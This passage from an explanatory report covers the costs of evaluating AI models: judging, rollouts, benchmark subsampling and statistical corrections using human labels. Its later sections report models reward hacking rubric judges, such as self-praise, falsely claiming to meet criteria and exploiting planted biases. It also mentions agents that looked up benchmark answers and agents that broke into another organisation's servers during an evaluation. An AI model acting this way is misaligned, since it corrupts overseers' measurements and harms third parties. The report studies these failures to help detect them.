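*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from pairs of better and worse answers, gives a similar formula for judging costs, with an extra factor for resending failed requests. It warns that judging can dominate an experiment's budget and recommends reporting the cost separately. Its experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo as judges because the benchmarks' official instructions specify them. Cheaper new models don't lower the cost of a benchmark that keeps its original judge so that scores stay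 comparable.

The number of tokens per verdict depends on the judging method as well as the answer being judged. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, judging one criterion at a time with DeepSeek's model cost 1.56 times as much, at list prices, as judging the whole rubric at once. A long rubric can also exceed the judge's context window. *RubriX* reports that a small judge with a 32,000-token window could fit at most 20 score levels if each description took 1,500 tokens.

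If a judge scores every turn, longer conversations need more verdicts. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026), which tests assistants that answer from a company's documents, estimates 1.4 cents a turn, or about $6.60 for 469 turns. Comparing several judges multiplies the number of verdicts. *PlaylistEval* (2026) had 17 models judge 630 pairs of answers about very long videos. One pass cost $340, or about 3 cents a verdict, and every variation on the experiment needed another pass.

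These judging bills are small. The large bills that people cite in this debate come mostly from somewhere else.

### Where the money went

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an article the EvalEval Coalition posted on the AI platform Hugging Face in April 2026, collects published evaluation costs. Its oldest figures are for HELM, a set of language-model tests that Stanford released in 2022. Testing one model on HELM cost between $85 and $10,926 in fees to the company that ran the model. A program scores the answers using labelled data and formulas, which costs almost nothing, so practically all of that money paid for running the models.

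The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL, compares AI agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 each. It doesn't give the share spent on judging, but the spread of costs suggests that it was very small. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that one task in HAL's web-browsing benchmark, Online Mind2Web, cost from 2 cents to $5.37 depending on the agent, with a median of 92 cents. If these costs include a fixed charge for judging each task, that charge is at most 2 cents, the total cost per task for the cheapest agent.

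Kapoor and colleagues also had language models search the logs of four benchmarks for shortcuts and mistakes, which is closer to judging open-ended work. Some agents had looked up the answers online, and others had booked flights with the wrong credit card. HAL's logs total 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them all once would cost about $500 at GPT-5.6 Luna's current price and $5,000 at Terra's, compared with the $40,000 spent producing them.

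The Hugging Face article estimates that running everything in HAL eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeated runs are useful because agents are inconsistent. On one customer-service benchmark, an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time on a single run may succeed in all eight runs only 25 per cent of the time. Each run is a fresh attempt, so nearly all of the extra $280,000 would pay for rollouts. Even in PaperBench, where grading is unusually expensive, it accounts for only $1,320 of the roughly $9,500 needed to test one agent.

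Longer reasoning has also raised the cost of running models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news report on Artificial Analysis' spending, compares two OpenAI models on the same seven benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote about 5.5 million tokens and cost $109 to test, while the reasoning model o1 wrote more than 44 million and cost $2,767. The bill for o1 was about 25 times as high because it used eight times as many tokens and each token cost about three times as much.

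The number of rollouts has also risen. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that by October 2026 HAL had 29,923 rollouts from 54 models, and that many combinations of model and benchmark were still missing because agent evaluations are so expensive. All this is good evidence that testing agents costs a lot, but weak evidence about the cost of verifiers, because a free, instant judge would have left these bills almost unchanged.

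### How much testing a team can skip

A team that wants a smaller bill can run only part of a benchmark. How much it can leave out depends on the kind of task:

| Kind of benchmark | Example | Full size | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in one go | HELM | about 65,000 questions | 100- to 200-fold |
| Tasks for agents | HAL, Terminal-Bench | 45 to 307 tasks | 2- to 3.5-fold |
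| Training new models | The Well | 80 training runs | almost none |

HELM's 65,000 questions are very repetitive. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) drew random subsets of the questions and checked whether the ranking of 37 models changed. A few hundred questions per scenario separated the models into groups of about two. The full benchmark could do no better, because neighbouring models often swapped places even with every question included. Their method first gives a new model a rough test with few questions, then uses more only if the model seems to be near the top.

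Perlitz and colleagues found that dropping questions from HELM was safe, but dropping whole scenarios made the ranking much less reliable. They also found that a different, equally reasonable choice of scenarios would probably have produced a different ranking. A small subset can therefore reproduce HELM's ranking without being a better guide than HELM to which model is best.

Agent benchmarks already have far fewer tasks, and success on one task is a poor predictor of success on another. In the benchmarks that Ndzomga studied, the average correlation between tasks ranged from 0.03 to 0.30. Results also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and controls when it retries. A subset of tasks that works for today's agents may not work for an agent with a new scaffold.

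Ndzomga's solution is to keep only tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. If a share p of agents solves a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to:

*p × (1 − p)*

This is highest when p is a half, and zero when every agent succeeds or every agent fails. The filter removed 44 to 70 per cent of the tasks and kept the rankings close to the originals. It predicted actual scores less well, so it is better suited to ranking agents than to measuring what an agent can do. It also needs results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and a sudden jump in ability can make the selected tasks too easy. On one science benchmark, only four of the 65 tasks fell in the middle range, too few for the method to work.

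Testing one neural network design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations and other scientific data, requires 80 training runs, one for every combination of 16 datasets and five settings. Each run takes 12 hours on a high-end chip. The Hugging Face article identifies no general way to shorten this kind of test, because each result depends on a trained model. Removing datasets saves money but narrows what the test measures.

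### Sampling the verdicts

Judging can be easier to sample than agent tasks when the answers already exist. A company that wants to know how often its support chatbot gives acceptable answers can judge a random sample of past conversations. If a share p is acceptable and the company judges n of them, the margin of error is about:

*margin = 2 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

With 400 verdicts, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points, whether there are ten thousand conversations or a million. For a million, that is 2,500 times fewer verdicts than judging every conversation, a far larger reduction than for HELM. But the estimate still includes any bias in the judge.

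The saving is smaller when a team also has to pay for the answers. A team that plans to judge only 100 agent rollouts has no reason to pay for 1,000, so it faces the same limits as Ndzomga. Once it has paid for a rollout, not judging it saves comparatively little.

Some uses need a verdict on every answer, not just a sample. Each pupil needs a score for their own work, and most of the training methods described earlier need a score for each attempt. Sampling is also bad at finding rare, serious errors. Experts judged that 3 per cent of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval contained a catastrophic error. At that rate, a random sample of 20 deliverables would include no catastrophic errors 54 per cent of the time.

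A team could also check only some of the criteria for each answer. Checking half the criteria costs about half as much if the judge rereads the answer for each one, but saves very little if the judge reads a long answer once and scores all the criteria together. A team can sometimes save money by using a cheaper judge instead of a smaller sample. In *Autorubric*, a judge that cost about a sixth as much as the expensive one ranked three research agents in the same order, though it gave them all higher scores. The top two agents were too close for either judge to separate reliably.

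### Agents that need larger budgets

Cutting the cost of rollouts too far can make an evaluation underestimate what an agent can do. *More compute, more capability* summarises experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. Evaluators usually stop an agent after it has used a set number of tokens. AISI raised that limit and found that many agents kept improving. In its cybersecurity tests, agents solved about 8 per cent of tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until the limit reached 30 million.

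The token limit also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures progress by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best current models from about two hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher limit. An accurate test of a new model may therefore need 20 times as many tokens as the usual test, regardless of the price per token.

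*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the experiments, which compared the usual computing limit for five benchmarks with a much higher one. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. They rose by only 0.3 points on HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within the usual limit. HealthBench is the only one of the five that uses a rubric to judge open-ended answers, so the evidence for bigger budgets comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work.

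McFadyen and colleagues left the judge's tokens out of their limits, so their results don't show how judging costs changed. But their method needs more verdicts than grading one answer per task. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit several answers per attempt. On HealthBench, taking the best submission instead of the first raised scores by 14 points, but finding the best one requires judging them all. With three submissions per attempt, one model would need 30 verdicts per task.

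### Ord's argument and the replies

If harder tasks need ever more tokens, the best agents could become too expensive to use. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, raised this possibility in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which he published in December 2025 and posted to the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2026. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time. By this measure, the best models' limit has grown from seconds to hours. Ord asked what it costs to reach that limit:

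*hourly cost = cost of running the agent on a task at its limit ÷ hours a person would need for the task*

The figures here are readings from a METR chart in which a human engineer costs $120 an hour. At their most economical task lengths, AI agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3. The cost rose steeply as they approached their limits on task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour.

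Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, practical uses of agents will lag further and further behind the record results. But he notes that the analysis covers only a few models and does not plot cost against release date, and that METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models.

Epoch AI replied that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available at release. Such a model is expensive at first, but the cost of matching it then falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a software project that costs $50,000 when an AI system can first complete it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. Epoch AI added that the fall may slow, and that small models copied from larger ones may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

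Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that if an agent uses ten times as many tokens to complete a task ten times as long, its cost relative to a person hasn't changed. The worrying case is when the cost rises as a fraction of what a person would charge. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came without such a rise, but its charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they aren't evidence for this. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether costs double faster than task lengths do.

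A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* reports OpenAI's view, roughly that the value of the work is also rising exponentially, so higher costs may be worth paying. That would justify the spending but not reduce it.

Epoch AI's reply and Ord's argument can both be right, since the first is about the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability and the second is about the cost of reaching the best performance so far. None of these writers estimated the cost of a verdict, but the same distinction applies to judging.

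### Whether verifiers must grow with the work

Harder work could make judging more expensive by giving the judge more to read or by requiring a more capable judge. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on both. In its benchmark of 305 tasks, an agent operates a computer, often for hundreds of steps. The judge reads the whole record, about 145,000 tokens including screenshots, and decides which steps advanced each of about nine subgoals. People took between five and 20 hours to label each record.

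| Judge | Cost per record | Agreement on steps | Agreement on the overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 3 cents | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 5 cents | 75.7 | 89.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum reasoning | 51 cents | 80.9 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 82 cents | 82.0 | 93.0 |
| A second person | – | 95.4 | 96.0 |

The agreement figures show how closely each judge matched the human labels, with 100 being a perfect match. A stronger judge matched them clearly better, but the gain from Terra to Sol was small. More reasoning made Terra and Sol worse at recognising when a subgoal was impossible. A difficult judging job can also narrow the choice of judges. Of the models Wang and colleagues tried, only OpenAI's accepted requests with hundreds of screenshots, and the others returned errors.

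Judging these records takes far more tokens than judging an essay, and the best machine judge still does worse than a person on individual steps. But even at the crowd-work rate of $16 an hour, five to 20 hours of human labelling would cost $80 to $320, roughly 100 to 400 times as much as Sol.

The amount a judge has to read doesn't always grow with the amount of work the agent does. A stage plan can fit on one page whether the agent used ten thousand tokens to draw it or ten million. The judge has to read the record of the agent's work only if it matters how the agent produced the plan. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent's methods will matter more as agents get better at reaching the right result by unacceptable means. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another organisation's servers during an evaluation. If Wang and colleagues are right, judges will have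 to read more even when the final product stays short.

It is also unclear how capable the judge has to be. McFadyen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to grade every model's HealthBench answers, including those of models released in 2026. The detailed rubric may make a small judge good enough, as small judges were on exams. But McFadyen and colleagues mention judge saturation as one possible reason scores stopped rising. A judge that can't distinguish a better answer from a worse one will give both the same score, and the evaluation will look cheap and stable while missing the improvement.

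A simple calculation separates a fixed task from the hardest task that agents can currently do. Let C be the cost of a verdict today, f the yearly fall in price and g the yearly growth in the tokens a judge needs for the hardest task. After t years:

*cost for the same task = C ÷ f^t*

*cost for the hardest task = C × (g ÷ f)^t*

The verdict on the hardest task gets more expensive if g is larger than f. AISI earlier estimated that the length of cybersecurity task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is 5.9-fold a year. If judges' reading grew just as fast, a verdict that costs $1 today would cost this much in two years:

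| Yearly fall in price | Same task | Hardest task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 35 cents | $12.00 |
| 5-fold | 4 cents | $1.39 |
| 10-fold | 1 cent | 35 cents |

The rates of price decline are Zhu's estimate for tokens and the range that Gundlach and colleagues give for benchmark runs. The cost of judging a fixed task falls in every row, while the cost of judging the hardest task could rise twelvefold or fall by two-thirds. The weakest assumption is the growth in how much judges read. Judges that read only finished products would probably need to read much less.

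A person's reading time would grow as well. If it also grew 5.9-fold a year, a $100 human review would cost about $3,500 after two years, and the machine judge would be cheaper relative to the person than it is today, even in the first row. Machine judges would become less competitive on the hardest tasks only if their token use outgrew human reading time by a larger factor than prices fell, or if they lost accuracy faster than people do.

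Nobody seems to have published the measurements that would settle this. Evaluators would need to choose a new set of the hardest open-ended tasks each year, save the agents' work and have several experts judge it independently. They could then look for the cheapest machine judge that agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other, and record its tokens, repeats and price alongside the experts' hours. Running each year's new judges on the earlier sets would show how the cost of judging a fixed task changes. Wang and colleagues' records, which include more than 67,000 human labels, could serve as one such set. Running a new judge on all of them costs between $10 and $250 at current prices.

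## How much human checking machine judges still need

A third position is that machine output will become so cheap and plentiful that people's time for checking it becomes the scarce and costly part. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) presents an economic model of this idea.

### A falling cost and a human limit

Every task in the model has two costs:

*cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

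*cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience*

A firm automates a task when that costs less than paying a person to do it. It can afford to verify the result when the cost to verify is below its budget for checking. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate, but the cost to verify depends only on people and on how long the result takes to appear. The model's central quantity is the difference:

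*measurability gap = share of tasks cheap enough to automate − share of tasks cheap enough to verify*

Subtracting the share of tasks that are cheap enough to verify from the share that are cheap enough to automate can understate how much automated work would go unchecked. Suppose 60 per cent of tasks are cheap enough to automate and 50 per cent are cheap enough to verify, but only 30 per cent are both. The gap is 10 points, but 30 per cent of tasks are cheap enough to automate and too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate those tasks anyway, unless liability or insurance makes them pay for the damage.

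In the model, the cost to verify also includes the whole period in which the approver is responsible for the outcome, in addition to the price of a verdict. An investment proposal might take an hour to read, but whoever approves it remains responsible until the investment succeeds or fails, perhaps years later.

Automation can also make verification more expensive. In the model, people gain experience through routine work and simulated practice, and lose it over time. If automation halves the time they spend on both, their experience eventually halves, and the cost to verify doubles if wages stay the same. Experts' corrections to machine work also become training data, which makes their own jobs cheaper to automate.

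The core model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, though in reality they would affect one another. For example, higher pay for scarce experts would raise the cost of checking but might also persuade more people to train. Catalini and colleagues don't fit their equations to data, so the model gives a direction of change but doesn't estimate how large the gap is or how fast it is growing. They cite a study that found a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is consistent with juniors getting less practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

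In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let machines verify too, so the cost to verify is the lower of the human cost and a machine cost that falls with computing power. They warn that this produces false confidence, because a machine checker may share the blind spots of the machine that did the work. They represent this with a large penalty for correlated errors, but they assume its size. Shared errors are a real problem, since language models repeated 96 per cent of Jev's most confident mistakes in the earlier comparison of cheap judges. A team can estimate how bad its own judge is by having people score some of the same answers.

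### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A machine judge's raw pass rate is usually biased. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails. If 80 per cent of the answers are good and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90 per cent, it passes 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20, or 74 per cent.

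Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, corrects the bias with a small human sample:

1. The machine scores a large set of answers.
2. People and the machine both score a smaller random sample from the same source.
3. The team averages the machine's scores on the large set, then adds the average difference between human and machine scores on the shared sample.

Suppose the machine passes 62 per cent of 10,000 answers. On a sample of 200 that both people and the machine judge, people pass 50 per cent and the machine passes 58 per cent. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 62 gives an estimated pass rate of 54 per cent.

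Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate. With N machine scores on the large set and n human scores on the sample:

*variance = variance of the machine scores ÷ N + variance of the differences ÷ n*

When the machine judge has scored a very large number of items, only the size and quality of the human-scored sample limit the accuracy of the result. If the judge is always exactly half a level too harsh, a few human scores are enough to measure the difference and correct it. Unpredictable errors take many more human scores to correct.

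An improved version, which *PPI++* (2023) describes, gives the machine a weight:

*estimate = average human score on the sample + weight × (average machine score on the large set − average machine score on the sample)*

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine. With the best weight and a very large N, the saving depends only on ρ, the correlation between human and machine scores:

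*labels needed with the judge ÷ labels needed without it = 1 − ρ²*

A label here is one human verdict. Suppose verdicts are pass or fail, people pass half the answers, and the judge wrongly passes as many answers as it wrongly fails. Then ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, is twice the agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 90 per cent of the time has a ρ of 0.8, so the team needs 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, as many labels as it would without the judge. At 66 per cent agreement, about what OpenAI's automated grader achieved on GDPval, ρ is 0.32 and the judge reduces the labels needed by only about a tenth.

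This table shows how many labels would estimate the pass rate to within about 5 percentage points:

| Judge's agreement with people | Labels with the best weight | Labels with a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 400 | 400 |
| 66% | 359 | 544 |
| 80% | 256 | 320 |
| 90% | 144 | 160 |
| 95% | 76 | 80 |

With a weight of 1, the 66 per cent judge is worse than no judge, because its errors add more noise than its verdicts remove. Chen and colleagues show that in large samples, no unbiased method for pass-or-fail verdicts can beat the figures for the best weight, so a team that wants to save more labels needs a better judge.

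At the RAND study's rate of $6.38 an essay for lay graders, 400 labels cost about $2,550 and 144 cost about $920. A team that already has expert scores, as RAND did, can use them if they come from a random sample of the kind of answers it wants to measure.

### When the saving is smaller

The example assumes unlimited machine verdicts. With 10,000 verdicts, the 90 per cent judge needs about 148 human labels instead of 144, and with 1,000 it needs about 184. The limit on verdicts hardly matters when the essays already exist, but it matters more when each extra answer requires an expensive agent rollout.

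The saving also depends on the pass rate. If people pass 90 per cent of the answers, a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity still agrees with them 90 per cent of the time, but it saves 39 per cent of the labels instead of 64. A judge that passed every answer would have the same agreement rate but save no labels.

Disagreement between experts also limits how many human labels a machine judge can save. If two experts agree 71 per cent of the time and each passes half the answers, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.42. Even a judge that gave the exact share of experts who would pass each answer could then save at most 42 per cent of the labels, because it could not predict which expert would grade the answer.

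*No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when a team uses the same small sample to choose the weight and to calculate the margin of error, the usual calculation makes the estimate look more precise than one based on human labels alone, even when the judge is useless. Choosing the weight on separate data avoids this but uses up some of the labels.

Developers often want to know which of two models is better. If both models attempt the same tasks, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the difference in their human scores and the difference in their machine scores. Chen and colleagues note that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the one for individual scores. For example, a judge could be good at telling easy tasks from hard ones, which gives a high correlation on individual scores, but poor at choosing between two answers to the same task.

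Prediction-powered inference needs a further adjustment for some evaluations, such as search engine tests, where people label individual documents but the final score is for the whole list of results. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes this adjustment and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

These results weaken the claim that human checking must grow with machine output, since the number of human labels needed to estimate a pass rate hardly depends on the number of answers. But a lawyer who has to approve each contract gains little from knowing that 54 per cent of them are acceptable. The limit on human checking in Catalini and colleagues' model is most relevant where someone is responsible for each result.

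### Sending doubtful cases to people

When every answer needs a verdict, the machine can judge them all and pass the doubtful ones to people. The cost is:

*total cost = number of answers × (machine price + share sent to people × human price)*

With 5 per cent of essays sent to a lay grader at the RAND prices, this gives the 32 cents an essay calculated earlier.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how much work to send to people when the goal is an accurate average. In the simplest version, the team chooses cases at random:

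*best share = √((machine price ÷ human price) × squared error ÷ (variance of human scores − squared error))*

The squared error is the average squared difference between the human and machine scores. For the 90 per cent judge in the earlier example, it is 0.1, and the variance of the human scores is 0.25. At the RAND prices, the best share of human verdicts is about 2 per cent. A budget of $1,000 then pays for about 7,400 machine verdicts and 152 human ones, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The same budget would pay for 157 human verdicts alone, with a margin of about 8 points. This version uses no weight, so the judge is worth using only if it agrees with people more than about 75 per cent of the time.

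Sending harder cases to people more often can work better than choosing cases at random. Angelopoulos and colleagues make the chance of a human check proportional to the expected size of the judge's error, and always send a case if that expected error is above a threshold. To keep the average unbiased, they give more weight to corrections on cases that were less likely to be checked, so a correction on a case with a 1-in-20 chance counts 20 times. The method improves on random choice only when some cases are predictably harder for the judge than others.

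Using the judge's uncertainty to choose which cases people check works badly when the judge is confidently wrong. If such cases have only a 1-in-100 chance of reaching a person, most samples will contain very few of them, and each one sampled will count 100 times. The estimate remains unbiased in theory but can vary widely from one sample to the next. Angelopoulos and colleagues list poor estimates of the judge's uncertainty and a lack of initial data among the practical difficulties.

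Confident errors do more harm when people check only the doubtful cases and the machine's other verdicts are final. Suppose a machine gives 10,000 verdicts, 800 of them wrong, and people recheck the 1,000 with the lowest confidence. If half the errors are in that group, people correct 400 and the other 400 remain undetected. The random check in Texas reduces this risk because it also covers answers that the engine scored with high confidence.

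A cascade sends doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) sets each judge's confidence threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a guaranteed rate. This saves human time, but the guarantee applies to the average and doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

### How training exploits a judge

So far, the answers have not changed in response to the judge. In reinforcement learning they do, because the model gets a reward for whatever the judge scores highly. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score as:

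*judge's score = true quality + bias + noise*

Training can raise a model's score by improving its answers or by finding something the judge overrates. A flaw in the judge that affects one ordinary answer in a thousand can become common once answers that trigger it earn higher rewards. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model's reward rises without the improvement it was supposed to measure. A judge that agreed with people before training may therefore agree much less afterwards. *RubricArmor* (2026) traces the finding to work from 2023, which found that training too hard against one learned judge eventually lowered the score from a better one.

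Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a judge's wrong credits develop during training. At Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong judge applying the rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

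| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the three models before training | New credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The medical model trained with the weak judge reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion. This supports the worry that judges share blind spots.

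The strong judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. On the medical questions, the three models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but the untrained model's for 78.4 per cent when they didn't. The trained answers were more complete, but also much longer and less accurate. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and 9 per cent penalised errors or unwanted content. Someone would still have to fix the rubric even if a more expensive judge applied it more faithfully.

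Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test by planting biases in a judge. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. In six of eight training runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to find a bias sooner when good answers already had the favoured feature. Training without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1.

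Self-praise also appears when no one has planted a bias. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the required explanation was missing. Its answers averaged 0.83 in training but only 0.42 when a language model regraded them.

Better judges and changing rubrics both help. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained with ordinary judges earned rising rewards while their scores from a separate reference judge began to fall. Models trained with reasoning judges scored very highly with the reference judge. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubric before training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the training target keeps changing.

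*Rubric Dropout* also uses a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade answers every 20 steps. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, a fixed bias in either judge can't explain the divergence. But in most of these experiments, a machine judge provides the reference scores. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their three models agreed with human graders about as much as people agree with one another, but they accept that the models may share errors with the judges under test.

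### The price of fresh labels

Human labels collected before training cover answers that the model may no longer write, so a team needs new labels as training continues. Suppose the machine judge starts passing every good answer and 40 per cent of the bad ones. If half the answers are good, the judge's pass rate is 70 per cent, which is 20 points too high. If the team combined 144 new labels with plenty of machine verdicts, and gave the verdicts the best weight, it could estimate the true rate to within about 6 points, easily enough to expose the error.

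Consider a training run of 500 steps with 1,024 answers each, which needs 512,000 verdicts. At the RAND study's prices for essays:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine judging of every answer | about $2,000 |
| Ten rounds of 144 human labels | about $9,200 |
| Human judging of every answer | about $3.3 million |

Human checking accounts for most of the cost of the mixed design, as expected under the third position, but the total is still less than half a per cent of the cost of all-human judging. For work as long as a GDPval task, at $86 a review, ten rounds would cost about $124,000. If the judge agreed with people only 66 per cent of the time, the same precision would require 359 labels a round, or about $309,000 in all.

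These amounts cover measuring the judge's errors, but not fixing them. Subtracting the judge's average error from every score would not help training methods that compare answers within a group, because the differences between answers would stay the same. To fix the errors, the team would have to rewrite the rubric, retrain the judge or choose another one, then check the result with more human labels.

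A cheap measure could make some of the human checks unnecessary. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then calculated how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reference judges' scores. With the weak judge, it showed when the model had stopped improving, even though the training reward kept rising. The measure needs no outside judge, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out.

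Getting the same experts to judge again can be harder than paying them. *EuroExec* (2026), which compares AI models with expert judgement on business decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organisers lose access to the original experts. New experts would give different scores, so the organisers would have to repeat the whole study to compare the models fairly.
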